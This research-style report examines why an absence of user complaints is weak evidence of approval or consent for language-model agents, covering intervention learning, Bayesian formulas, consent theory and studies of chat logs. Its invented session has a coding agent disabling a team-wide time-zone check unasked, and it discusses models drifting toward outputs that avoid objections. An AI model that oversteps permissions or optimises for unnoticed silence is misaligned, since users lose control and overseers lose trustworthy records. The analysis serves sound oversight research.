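# Reading absent user complaints as approval in deployed language-model agents

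## What the problem is and where it comes from

Assistants built on large language models generate text, and agents also edit files, run commands and operate other software. Both leave a detailed record of how people use them, which developers can use to improve the product. Much of this record consists of things users did not do, such as edit an answer, complain or stop an action. Treating these absences as signs that the user was content is a form of *implicit feedback*, a judgement inferred from users' behaviour rather than from ratings they give. The inference requires no effort from the user and is often right, but it is unreliable when the user did not look, did not understand, or did not think an objection was worth making. A system that learns from the record may then repeat behaviour that nobody wanted, or act under permissions that nobody meant to give.

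### One session and its log

In an invented but ordinary session, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test that checks how a booking application reads dates. The agent edits four files. The developer reads and likes the change to the first, which contains the faulty date function. Another file is a help page with an outdated example. The developer did not ask for it to be corrected, but happens to see the correction and is pleased. The developer scrolls past the other two files, which call the date function.

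The agent then shows a *permission prompt*, a request that the user allow or refuse an action before it runs. The command would delete the project's installed packages and download them again. The developer clicks "allow" after one second. Finally, the agent turns off a team-wide setting that stops the build whenever a date lacks a time zone. The test passes, nobody notices the change, and the developer closes the window.

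The log of this session records four edits that the user didn't revert, one prompt that the user answered with "allow", and one settings change that the user didn't undo. The user never complained or interrupted. A program that checks only for objections counts all six actions as successful.

In this report, an *objection* is any recorded act by which a user rejects or corrects an output or action, such as an edit, a complaint, a refusal, an interruption or an undo. *Silence* is the absence of any recorded objection. *Approval* is a user's favourable judgement of an output or action they have understood, so a click on "allow" is only evidence of approval. *Authorisation* is permission that makes the agent's action legitimate, whether or not the user would like the result.

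| Action | Objection in the log | Approval | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of the date function | none | yes | yes, through the request |
| Correction of the help page | none | yes | no |
| Edits to the two calling files | none | none: unread | yes, if the repair needed them |
| Reinstalling the packages | none | doubtful: one second | yes, through the click |
| Switching off the setting | none | none: unseen | no |

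The log entry is the same in every row, while the other two columns vary independently. The developer approved of the help page without having authorised it, and authorised the command but showed little sign of having judged it. The developer neither approved of nor authorised the change to the setting. That change was an *overreach*, an action outside what the user asked for or authorised. It was probably also *unwanted*, meaning that the developer would reject it if they saw and understood it.

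An agent's *latitude* is the range of actions it takes without asking first. Here it included edits to any project file, even shared settings, but no commands. If the six successes in the log become a reason to ask less often, the agent's latitude will grow even though only some of that evidence reflects anyone's judgement.

### Learning from an operator who can take over

Roboticists worked with this inference before language-model products existed. When a person supervises a self-driving machine and can take the controls, a takeover counts as an objection and the rest of the time counts as silence. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) explicitly uses both. Its method, Expert Intervention Learning, trains the controller of a one-tenth-scale model car in rounds. The controller is the program that chooses the car's next movement by calculating a penalty for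 each of 64 short manoeuvres and picking the one with the lowest penalty.

1. The car drives under its current controller while a person watches, ready to take over.
2. After a takeover, the method divides the record. It labels the last 15 steps before the takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad, and everything earlier as good enough. It keeps the person's own driving as an example to copy.
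3. Training adjusts the costs to fit the labels. Write C(s, a) for the cost of manoeuvre a in situation s, and B for a fixed threshold. A good-enough step should satisfy C(s, a) ≤ B and a bad step C(s, a) > B, and the manoeuvre that the person chose should cost less than every alternative in the same situation. Each violation adds a penalty that grows with its size.
4. The new data join those from all earlier rounds, the controller trains on the whole set, and the car drives again.

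The second step relies on silence. Nobody judged the early part of the drive, which gets its label only because the supervisor did not touch the controls. The 15 steps allow for trouble that begins before the takeover. Spencer and colleagues chose that number because the controller plans 15 steps ahead, which is usually longer than a person's reaction time.

The stretches where the person did not intervene carried information, because they supplied examples of smooth driving. For comparison, Spencer and colleagues ran HG-DAgger, an earlier method that copies the person's recoveries and discards the rest. On a right-hand corner, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 560 steps of driving, against 1,120 for their own method, but it settled into a weaving course with steering about 60 per cent jerkier. Recoveries are abrupt, so a controller trained only on them learns to drive abruptly.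 *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) builds on the idea of learning from silence by modelling when people intervene, so that moments without an intervention also count as evidence about the action taken.

Other methods use the takeovers in training as *reward*. A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the many numbers inside it that training sets. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output or action, and a person, a rule or a second model assigns it a number, the reward. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that actions with higher rewards become more probable. After many repetitions, the model mostly produces what scored well. Training on user behaviour means taking the rewards, or examples for the model to imitate, from the record of use. The algorithm has no other information about what users judge good, so if the rewards reflect only whether users pressed a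 button, the model moves towards whatever leaves the button unpressed, even when users would judge it bad.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses about the simplest reward of this kind. The step just before a takeover gets −1, and every other step gets 0. Zero is the highest possible score, so a step the operator watched and approved of scores the same as one that passed while the operator wasn't watching. In the paper's experiments, the method did on average two to three times as well as the best variants of DAgger, the family of imitation methods that includes HG-DAgger, and its advantage grew as the supervisors' own driving or handling got worse. The operator's corrections can be clumsy because the method does not depend on copying them, but Luo and colleagues state that the choice of *when* to intervene must correlate with how poorly the machine is doing.

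### Supervisors who watch and supervisors who do not

That requirement is reasonable for the model car. Its supervisor watched runs of 10 to 15 metres and was told to intervene as consistently as possible. The supervisor can see a wall approaching, can take over with one movement, and will soon see a crash if they do nothing. The *objection rate*, the probability that a user objects to something unwanted, is therefore high, so silence is good evidence of approval.

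Studies on ordinary roads also offer some support. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of drivers using an automatic speed controller, in which more frequent voluntary interventions were associated with lower reported satisfaction. Such a correlation can support a claim about a driver's satisfaction over many trips, but it is much weaker evidence that the driver was satisfied with how the controller handled a particular bend where they didn't intervene.

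Silence is weaker evidence of approval when the supervisor pays less attention, as robotics research shows. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues could set how much bad driving their artificial supervisor tolerated. When it tolerated a lot, the learner failed to learn because it received neither corrections nor demonstrations. A follow-up paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), added a car-racing game with a software supervisor that often scored similar-looking situations very differently. Some bad moments were therefore labelled "good enough", and the learner's performance stopped improving. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues take this as an indication of how a novice human might affect the system, though they did not test one.

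In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), human supervisors oversaw a simulated car in traffic, and some of their takeovers came late although nobody had told them to delay. Sometimes they did not react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover. When Zhu and colleagues trained a controller on these data with the labelling of Expert Intervention Learning, every test run on a four-lane highway ended in a crash or other terminal failure. HG-DAgger, which makes no use of silence, failed in 85 per cent of runs. Their own method, which also has supervisors estimate afterwards how late each takeover was, failed in 34 per cent of runs with some additional unsupervised driving data and 50 per cent without it.

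So on the highway, counting silence as approval was worse than ignoring it. On a roundabout, counting it helped, with 30 per cent of runs failing against 36 per cent for HG-DAgger, and at an intersection the two methods were nearly level. The highway result shows that late objections can turn a useful signal into a harmful one, but it doesn't show how often that happens, and it comes from a comparison run by researchers proposing a competing method. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that supervisors relax as the machine improves, which would make silence least reliable when it is most common. This is plausible, but they built it into the experiment by raising the target level of tolerance over time, and did not measure it.

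Inattention explains only part of why users don't complain. People also seem to object more to a lack of progress than to a single bad action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot through 24 training runs. The quality of the robot's actions was almost the same whether or not people took over, but takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the robot had stopped making progress. This was a small pilot, but if the pattern is general, an uncontested run shows that the task seemed to be progressing and shows little about any individual action in it. The time-zone setting in the session above was a single bad action in a task that was going well.

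Drivers intervene reliably at some curves but not at other, comparable ones, so Schwager and colleagues conclude that an average driver cannot supply the consistent supervision that methods like Expert Intervention Learning need. Their driving function therefore adjusts its stored speed only where the driver intervened, and does not treat a lack of intervention as approval. In a simulator study with 43 drivers, all regular users of driver assistance, satisfaction rose and interventions became rarer. The satisfaction measure matters because a fall in interventions alone could have had other causes.

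Silence also means different things from different people. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) let users train a virtual agent with explicit reward and punishment, then sorted 227 training sessions by the feedback users gave. In 125 sessions, users usually rewarded correct actions and usually didn't respond to incorrect ones, so silence pointed to a mistake. In 6, the pattern was reversed and silence pointed to a correct action. In most of the rest, users responded to both kinds of action. A driver can't praise the car through the steering wheel, which is one reason silence tends to mean "acceptable" in driving. That tendency may not carry over to a product with a button for praise. Instructions also matter. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people evaluate moves in the game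 Pac-Man and found that they were silent 30 per cent of the time. The usefulness of the data depended both on what these teachers had been told about the meaning of their silence and on how the learning program interpreted it.

### Three signals and two places where they act

In products built on language models, the inference rests on three signals. The first is *unedited output*, an answer that the user neither corrects nor disputes before moving on. For example, *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a language model to classify users' replies in past conversations as positive or negative feedback. The model's instructions list "simply move on to the next stage" among the positive signs, although they also say to lean towards negative when a reply sounds neutral. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues trained a social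 chatbot on related signals, such as the length and sentiment of users' replies. Human evaluators found the new models better than the original, but some of the signals also led to more replies with undesirable properties.

The second signal is the *accepted suggestion*, typically code that an editor proposes and the programmer accepts with a keystroke. The third is the *approved tool action*, in which the user answers a permission prompt to let the agent use a tool, meaning any program or service it can operate. Both require the user to act, which makes them look stronger than an unedited answer. But the user may act by reflex, and can scrutinize prompts less as they accumulate.

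The user of such a product is less able to object than the supervisor of the model car, who watches one continuous process and can see failures within seconds. A developer who accepts forty lines of code may lack the time or knowledge to check them. A fault may appear weeks later in someone else's work, when no one connects it with the session that produced it and the log has already recorded that session as a success.

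One way the log can affect later behavior is through training, which changes the model's weights. If the session above became training data, with each uncontested action treated as a positive example, the resulting model would be slightly more likely to switch off an inconvenient check. This would apply to every user, even in projects where no one had ever left such an action unchallenged. A single session has almost no influence, but an error that users regularly miss recurs across many sessions and shifts the weights in the same direction each time. The effect is also hard to trace, because no individual weight corresponds to "may change settings".

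The running system can also change through its rules and memory while the weights stay the same. A new rule might allow the reinstall command without a prompt, and a stored note might record that this developer prefers not to be asked about packages. The driving function of Schwager and colleagues works this way, storing a speed for each stretch of road. Such changes usually affect one user or team, start with the next session, and are stored in a form that a person can read and delete. They also change the logs used for later inferences. Once the reinstall command runs without a prompt, the developer has nothing to refuse, so the next log will contain one fewer occasion when the developer could have objected.

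## Working out what a missing complaint is evidence of

Silence is strong evidence of approval only when the objection rate, *q*, is high, and several quite different things can lower it.

### From a fault to a recorded objection

An unwanted result produces a recorded objection only if six things happen. Each can fail, as these invented cases illustrate:

1. *The user sees the result.* A developer never opens the settings file that the agent changed.
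2. *The user recognises the fault.* A chatbot gives a wrong date with a plausible reference, and a student copies it into an essay.
3. *The user can object.* An agent runs overnight and posts its results to a page that has no reply box.
4. *The user thinks it worth the effort.* An answer misses the point, so the user closes the window and searches the web instead.
5. *The user objects in time.* A price in a generated spreadsheet turns out to be wrong three weeks later.
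6. *The system records the objection.* A programmer repairs the agent's code in a different editor, which sends nothing back.

The objection rate, q, is the product of these six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If every step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, q is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. If one step succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, q cannot exceed 10 per cent. A more prominent "report a problem" button therefore does little to increase complaints about faults that users don't recognise.

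*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some evidence on how often users check an assistant's work. Anthropic used a language model to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with its assistant, Claude. In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in those conversations than in the rest, but checked less. The share who clarified their goal, for instance, was 14.7 percentage points higher, while the share who identified missing context was 5.2 points lower, the share who checked facts 3.7 points lower, and the share who questioned Claude's reasoning 3.1 points lower.

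Anthropic offers three possible explanations, and silence means something different under each. If polished work looks finished, users may miss its faults, and q falls. If people ask for artifacts mostly when precision matters less, fewer of the results are unwanted. And if users test artifacts elsewhere, by running the code or showing a colleague the draft, they may find the fault without leaving a trace in the conversation. The data are correlational, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

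Anthropic found that users who refined Claude's work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as users who didn't. Part of that difference follows from the categories, since anyone who questions an answer is already continuing the exchange. Still, users who accept the first answer and move on are the standard example of a log with no complaint, and they showed the fewest signs of checking.

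Dissatisfied chatbot users can leave without complaining. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model classify 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Among the failures without an open complaint, the most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly abandons the conversation. In two other patterns, the fault goes unrecognised. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot pursues a different goal from the user's, but plausibly enough that neither party remarks on it. In a "confidence trap", it gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Each of these three patterns appeared in more conversations than visible failure did. The walkaway label is the least certain of the three, because satisfied users also leave once they have what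 they need.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes cases where the user can see a failure but has no real opportunity to stop the action before it takes effect. In other cases, the user tries to stop the agent but does not regain control, or cannot undo what it did. These problems can discourage users from objecting. Someone who knows that an email has already gone out may see no point in telling the agent that it shouldn't have sent it.

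### What one silence is worth

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 results are unwanted and that users never object to results they want. If users object to 90 per cent of the unwanted results, they object to 45 and say nothing about the other 5. Of the 955 results that draw no complaint, about 0.5 per cent are then unwanted. If users object to only 10 per cent of the unwanted results, 45 unwanted results remain among the 995 that draw no complaint, or about 4.5 per cent. The chance that a result was unwanted was 5 per cent before anyone reacted, so silence from these users barely lowers it.

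The general formula follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has been observed:

P(unwanted | silence) = b(1 − q) / [b(1 − q) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Here *b* is the prior probability that a result is unwanted, and *f* is the probability that a user objects to a wanted one, for instance by rewording a sentence they were content with. The numerator is the share of all results that are unwanted and meet with silence. The denominator is the share of all results that meet with silence. With f = 0, the formula gives these risks:

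| Objection rate q | Risk after silence, b = 5% | Risk after silence, b = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 17.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 27.8% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 30.0% |

When no one complains, the remaining risk is about the same for attentive users of an unreliable agent (4.1 per cent) as for inattentive users of a reliable one (4.5 per cent), and the log looks the same in both cases. The attentive users have found most of the faults, whereas the inattentive users have done very little to lower the risk, which is low almost entirely because the agent is reliable.

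Writing the formula in odds, the chance that a result is unwanted divided by the chance that it is wanted, isolates what silence contributes:

odds after silence = b/(1 − b) × (1 − q)/(1 − f)

If q equals f, the last factor is 1 and silence is not evidence either way. If f is larger than q, silence makes it *more* likely that the result is unwanted. This could happen if users rework text they understand and like but leave alone whatever they can't follow. With b = 5 per cent, q = 10 per cent and f = 20 per cent, silence raises the risk from 5 to 5.6 per cent.

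Potts and Sudhof's counts allow a rough calculation for real conversations. Their model labelled 62,557 of the 100,000 as failures. Users gave an open sign of the problem in 12 per cent of these, no sign in 79 per cent, and a mixture in 9 per cent. The objection rate is therefore about 12 per cent, or 21 per cent if the mixed cases count as objections. With the higher figure and f = 0, silence lowers the chance that a conversation failed from 63 to 57 per cent.

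This figure only approximates users' judgements, because a language model decided what counted as a failure. In a trial on 10,000 conversations, two models agreed on 94 per cent of those decisions, but both could be wrong where they agreed. The figure also depends on how long the conversations were. In 63 per cent of them, the user sent a single message and so had no later one in which to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures without any sign fell to 50 per cent. However, that comparison overrepresents objections, because it selects users who wrote again, which anyone complaining in a chat has to do.

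The chatbots in these conversations are also old. When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests, the failure rate dropped from 41.7 per cent to under 10. No user saw the new answers, so the experiment provides evidence about b but not about whether people now complain more. If b is 10 per cent and q is still 21 per cent, silence lowers the chance of failure only from 10 to about 8 per cent. Most silences would then follow good answers, mainly because most answers are good.

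### Why repeated silence misleads

An agent that has done the same thing twenty times without an objection looks much safer than one that has done it once. Suppose the user either wants this kind of action every time or never wants it, with a 5 per cent chance that they never do. If q is 10 per cent and the user has a fresh chance of noticing on each occasion, the probability that an unwanted action draws no objection in twenty occasions is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Twenty occasions without an objection therefore reduce the chance that the user never wants the action to about 0.6 per cent, so repetition can make even a weak signal useful.

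Now suppose that one user in ten always looks and the others never do. Averaged over users, q is still 10 per cent, so checking each user once would not reveal the difference. But the probability that a given user misses an unwanted action all twenty times is now 90 per cent, because nine users in ten never look. After twenty silences from that user, the risk is still 4.5 per cent, the same as after the first.

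Silence from twenty different users restores the lower figure, provided that each has a separate chance of noticing the fault. That condition fails when a fault is hidden from everyone, such as a changed setting that no screen displays. If one fault in ten is visible to all users and the rest to none, the risk remains 4.5 per cent whether twenty users stay silent or a thousand do. A team that uses past silence to justify giving an agent more latitude should therefore count the separate opportunities to notice a fault, which may be far fewer than the uncontested actions.

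A long record without complaints can be evidence that the user isn't checking the agent's actions. Suppose an agent takes twenty different actions, each with its own 5 per cent chance of being unwanted. A user who checks every action would find nothing to object to only 36 per cent of the time, while a user who never checks would always stay silent. If one user in ten checks and the rest never do, a user who has stayed silent about all twenty actions has only about a 4 per cent chance of being one who checks, so their next silence is weaker evidence of approval than their first.

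### Teachers whose silence means different things

Some research on teaching machines treats the meaning of silence as something to learn about each person. In the experiments by Loftin and colleagues described earlier, silence means giving neither reward nor punishment. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, published in 2014, model this with three numbers. The teacher misjudges whether an action was correct with probability ε. After an action they judge correct, they stay silent with probability μ⁺, and after one they judge incorrect, with probability μ⁻. The chance of silence is then:

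- after a correct action, (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- after an incorrect action, εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

These expressions replace 1 − f and 1 − q in the formula above. If b = 5 per cent and ε = 10 per cent, silence from a teacher who rewards most correct actions and ignores most mistakes (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9) raises the chance of a mistake to 19 per cent. Silence from a teacher with the opposite habits lowers it to about 1 per cent. A teacher who responds to nearly everything is silent equally often after both kinds of action, so the chance stays at 5 per cent.

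SABL, one of the two algorithms in the paper, needs the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. For each situation, it keeps a probability that each possible action is the correct one. After every response or silence, it multiplies each probability by how likely that reaction would be if that action were correct. The other algorithm, I-SABL, also estimates how often the teacher is silent after right and wrong actions. It bases these estimates on situations where explicit rewards and punishments have already made the correct action fairly clear, and uses them to interpret silence elsewhere.

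Loftin and colleagues tested them by asking people to train an animated dog to run towards rats approaching a field. I-SABL reached completely correct behaviour in 50 per cent of sessions, against 23 per cent for a version of SABL that assumed teachers respond equally to right and wrong actions. The participants in this comparison came from dog-training forums, and dog trainers often reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. Their silence was therefore unusually informative, which favours an algorithm that can use it.

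Habits vary between groups of people and can change during a session. In three later studies with paid online workers, Loftin and colleagues found that teachers usually responded to both right and wrong actions in 446 of 519 sessions. They followed the pattern under which silence means "right" in only 4. In about 7 per cent of sessions in one earlier study, users began by mostly rewarding and later punished mistakes too, possibly because mistakes stood out once the agent was mostly correct. All of these people knew they were teaching and had a button for praise, so they were not ordinary users of a product.

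In the Pac-Man experiment by Cederborg and colleagues, participants first judged moves in recorded games without any instruction about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that Pac-Man would take it to mean it could have done better. All of them judged mirror images of the same games. The learner did better when it treated silence as "good", even with data from participants who were told that silence meant "bad".

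A control test by Cederborg and colleagues suggests that reading silence as praise can work even if people don't mean it that way. They also trained the learner on data that marked every move as good, with no human judgement, and this worked better than marking every move as bad. The moves came from games that the experimenters had played and were better than random ones, so b was low and "silence means good" was a fair guess whatever the teachers had in mind. The same problem arises with an agent that is usually right, because a product team that treats silence as approval will see good results whether or not its users are judging anything.

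Teachers also gave less useful data when told that silence would count as "no mistake". The learner's average score was 447 instead of 462 on one game board, and 371 instead of 413 on the other. Cederborg and colleagues did not establish why. Telling users that the system will treat silence as approval may therefore fail to improve the data, although it could affect whether their silence amounts to permission.

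### When silence counts as consent

The formula concerns approval rather than authorisation. Philosophers have separately asked whether doing nothing can give permission, and Simmons thinks it sometimes can (*Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, 1979). In his example, the chair of a company board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections, and hears none. By staying silent, the members have consented and now have a duty to come on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions for such consent, all of which must hold. The agent's unnoticed change to the time-zone setting, in the session described earlier, fails three of them.

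| Condition for silence to be consent | The change to the time-zone setting |
|---|---|
| The person knows that the situation calls for their consent | No: the developer was unaware of the change |
| There is a reasonable period for objections, and the person knows how to object | No: the agent invited none |
| The person knows when that period ends | No: there was no deadline |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Yes, for someone who knows where the setting is |
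| Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences | Yes |

An agent could try to meet these conditions by announcing that it will switch off the check at three o'clock unless the developer replies "no". If the developer reads and understands the message but doesn't reply, the silence may well be consent. But a developer who is at lunch wouldn't reply either, so the agent needs a sign that the message has reached someone. The chair of a meeting gets that sign by looking round the table.

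Simmons requires the silent person to intend to consent. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, required only a belief, according to the web article *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*. On his definition, an act or omission is consent if the person believes that it will change what someone else may or must do, that it will do so because they hold this belief, and that observers will understand it that way. A user who has read that unreversed changes become permissions, and who carries on working, might consent on Raz's account without meeting Simmons's requirement. A user who doesn't know about the rule does not consent on either account.

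Silence can count as consent without being good evidence of approval. Simmons says that a board member who keeps quiet out of nervousness about the chair has still consented, because the obstacle is too small to matter. But that member may dislike the new date, so their silence is poor evidence of approval. Someone may also be thoroughly in favour of a plan without having consented to it. Simmons distinguishes consenting from having an attitude of approval, and from behaving in a way that shows one *would* have consented if asked. So an agent that correctly predicts the developer would have agreed to the settings change still does not have the developer's permission.

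European data-protection law is stricter than Simmons. Under Recital 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* (2016), consent to the processing of personal data needs a clear affirmative act, and "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" do not qualify. Mondaq's *Pre-Checked Boxes Do Not Constitute Valid Consent Under GDPR* describes a case in which an EU court applied this reasoning to a pre-checked box for cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's device. The rule matters for an agent that relies on a user's consent to process personal data, and the recital adds that consent has to cover every purpose of the processing. It does not settle whether a coding agent may alter a build setting, because that need not involve personal data.

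### Estimating the objection rate

A developer cannot work out q from a log of objections alone. If users object to 1 per cent of results, it may be that 1 per cent are unwanted and users object to all of them, or that 10 per cent are unwanted and users object to a tenth of them. To tell which, the developer has to find out whether users wanted the results they didn't object to.

Developers can estimate q, the share of faults that users object to, by using *planted checks*. These are known faults that the developer inserts deliberately and that a safeguard must remove before they have any effect. If users object to 20 out of 200, q is about 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 15 per cent. An experiment on permission prompts did something similar with 1,053 testers. Planted checks give the most direct measurement because the developer knows which results are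 faulty, but they take up users' time and can damage their trust. The estimate will be too high if planted faults are more obvious than real ones, or if users look harder because they know about the checks.

Experts can instead audit a random sample of results and label each as wanted or unwanted without seeing how the user reacted. Comparing their labels with the log gives b, q and f together, for the faults that occur in use. This takes a lot of work. If b is 5 per cent, an audit of 1,000 results finds only about 50 unwanted ones, and if users objected to 5 of those, the confidence interval for q runs from about 4 to 21 per cent. Potts and Sudhof note that reviewing a single conversation thoroughly can require a person to do extensive research, which is one reason they used models to label conversations.

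Small errors in an audit can distort q badly. Suppose users object to 45 of the 50 unwanted results and to nothing else, so q is 90 per cent. If the auditors also wrongly label 5 per cent of the 950 wanted results as unwanted, they add about 48 apparent faults that nobody objected to, and their estimate of q drops to 46 per cent. Auditors are likely to make this mistake when they don't know what the user was trying to do. Some of the silent failures counted by Potts and Sudhof may have been mislabelled in this way, in which case the true objection rate in those conversations was higher than 21 per cent. If auditors instead miss the same faults that users miss, the estimate is too high.

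Delayed outcomes such as bug reports, refunds and failed builds can expose faults that users missed at the time. The developer traces each outcome to the session that caused it, then divides the number of faults that users objected to immediately by the total number found, early or late. Many organisations already collect these data, but they take weeks or months to arrive, and linking them to sessions takes work. Faults that never surface, or that nobody connects with the agent, are missing from the total, which makes the estimate of q too high.

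The developer can also ask a few users, chosen at random, about a result they left alone. It is better to show the user exactly what changed, explain its effect, and ask whether they would keep it than to ask "was this all right?", because someone who overlooked the fault will probably say yes to that. The user's answer then comes closest to the definition of *unwanted*, since it is their own judgement after seeing and understanding the result. Each question interrupts someone, so the sample has to stay small. People who answer are probably more attentive than those who don't, and some will be polite about work they would have thrown away.

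A single average can hide large differences, whatever method is used. In Potts and Sudhof's data, openly visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users can recognise a mistake and say so. An objection rate measured on programmers' conversations would be too high for creative writing, where silent mismatches were especially common. Separate estimates for each kind of result and user require larger samples, but a developer needs them to correct training labels with q.

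The developer can also use planted checks to test whether repeated silences from one user are independent, by planting two unrelated faults of similar difficulty at different times for the same group of users. If q is 10 per cent and each user is equally likely to notice either fault, independently of the other, about 1 per cent of users will object to both. If one user in ten always looks and the others never do, 10 per cent will object to both, and the developer learns no more about a repeated action from twenty of a user's silences than from one.

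## Labelling unedited and uncontested answers

A conversation log contains messages, not judgements. To train a model on it, a developer has to decide what each answer was worth. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Cut each conversation into examples. An example consists of the conversation so far, the assistant's answer, and whatever the user did next. A conversation with five answers gives five overlapping examples.
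2. Label each answer, for instance as good or bad, according to what the user did next.
3. Train on the labels. The assistant can imitate the good answers directly, or the developer can train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts the label of a new answer.
4. If there is a reward model, use it to pick the best of several candidate answers, or to supply the rewards in reinforcement learning.

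The user's next message is available in the second step but not when a reward model scores a new answer. The reward model therefore learns to apply the developer's labelling rule, including its mistakes.

A developer can treat an answer that drew no objection in three ways. *Counting it as good* uses the whole log and takes no extra work. This is nearly right if the objection rate q is high or the assistant rarely gives unwanted answers. *Leaving it unlabelled* avoids training the model on the absence of a reaction, but it discards much of the log and keeps only data from users who react. *Weighting it* gives the answer partial credit based on an estimate of q for that kind of task. This keeps the data and accounts for failures that users didn't report, but the estimate has to come from outside the log, and any error in it carries over into the labels.

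### Counting silence as good

The crudest way to treat silence as approval is to train a model to imitate every answer in the log. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* as a check on their own method. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the logged answers in WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent. Its scores for instruction following, mathematics and coding, creative writing, and knowledge also fell.

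The experiment gives a reason not to train a model to imitate every answer in a log, but it isn't a fair test of treating a lack of complaints as approval. Users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations, and the model imitated those answers too. Some answers also came from older models that were weaker than the one being trained.

Edits allow a closer look, because they show which parts of an answer the user changed. In a writing assistant, the user receives a draft and either edits it or leaves it alone. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, call an unchanged draft an "empty edit" and give it an edit cost of zero, the lowest possible. What it teaches the model depends on the training method:

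- *Imitating the final text.* The unchanged draft is its own target, so training makes the model more likely to write it again. Silence counts as good.
- *Preferring the final text to the draft.* Training widens the gap between the model's scores for the two texts. If the texts are identical, the gap is zero whatever the model does, and the example has no effect. Silence stays unlabelled.
- *Predicting the edit cost.* The unchanged draft has the same cost as a perfect one, so silence again counts as good. Misra and colleagues analyse this method mathematically but did not test it.

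Even a user who edits a draft is silent about the sentences they leave alone. Misra and colleagues tested the effect of this with simulated users, played by a language model with a list of style preferences. A "strong" user edits each draft to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak" user picks a few preferences each time and ignores the rest. The researchers collected 20,000 summaries with edits from each kind of user, trained a model on them, and measured how much a strong user then had to change in 200 new summaries. The table gives the average number of changes divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

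| Training method | Trained on strong users' edits | Trained on weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Imitation and preference combined | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitating users' edits worked when users corrected every fault but barely helped when they corrected only some, though those results varied widely between runs. When a different language model played the user at test time, imitating weak users' edits did slightly better, reducing the cost from 0.86 to 0.77.

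Collecting more edits from weak users may not solve the problem. Misra and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between imitation and the best possible model. Part of the bound shrinks as the data grow, but another part, proportional to (1 − γ) × D, does not. Here γ is the lowest probability that the user turns a draft into the ideal text, and D is the distance between the original model's behaviour and the ideal. Users who leave many faults alone have a low γ. The corresponding bound for preference training has no such term, but preference training made the summaries worse when the edits came from strong users. On a second task, writing emails, it beat imitation with both kinds of user. Real users may differ from both kinds, and Misra and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

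### Leaving silent turns unlabelled

A developer who trains only on users' reactions must first identify them. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. Negative feedback included rephrased requests and requests for missing detail. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of the 34 conversations from WildChat and 43 of the 74 usable ones from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. Nearly all of this feedback was negative.

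These shares are too high to represent logs in general. A user who leaves after one answer never writes a second message, and the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had selected them for their feedback.

Automatic detection misses much of this feedback. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find it, the model caught 35.9 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none. A missed objection looks like silence in the data, so if users object to half of all unwanted answers and the detector catches 36 per cent of those objections, the data will show objections to only 18 per cent of unwanted answers.

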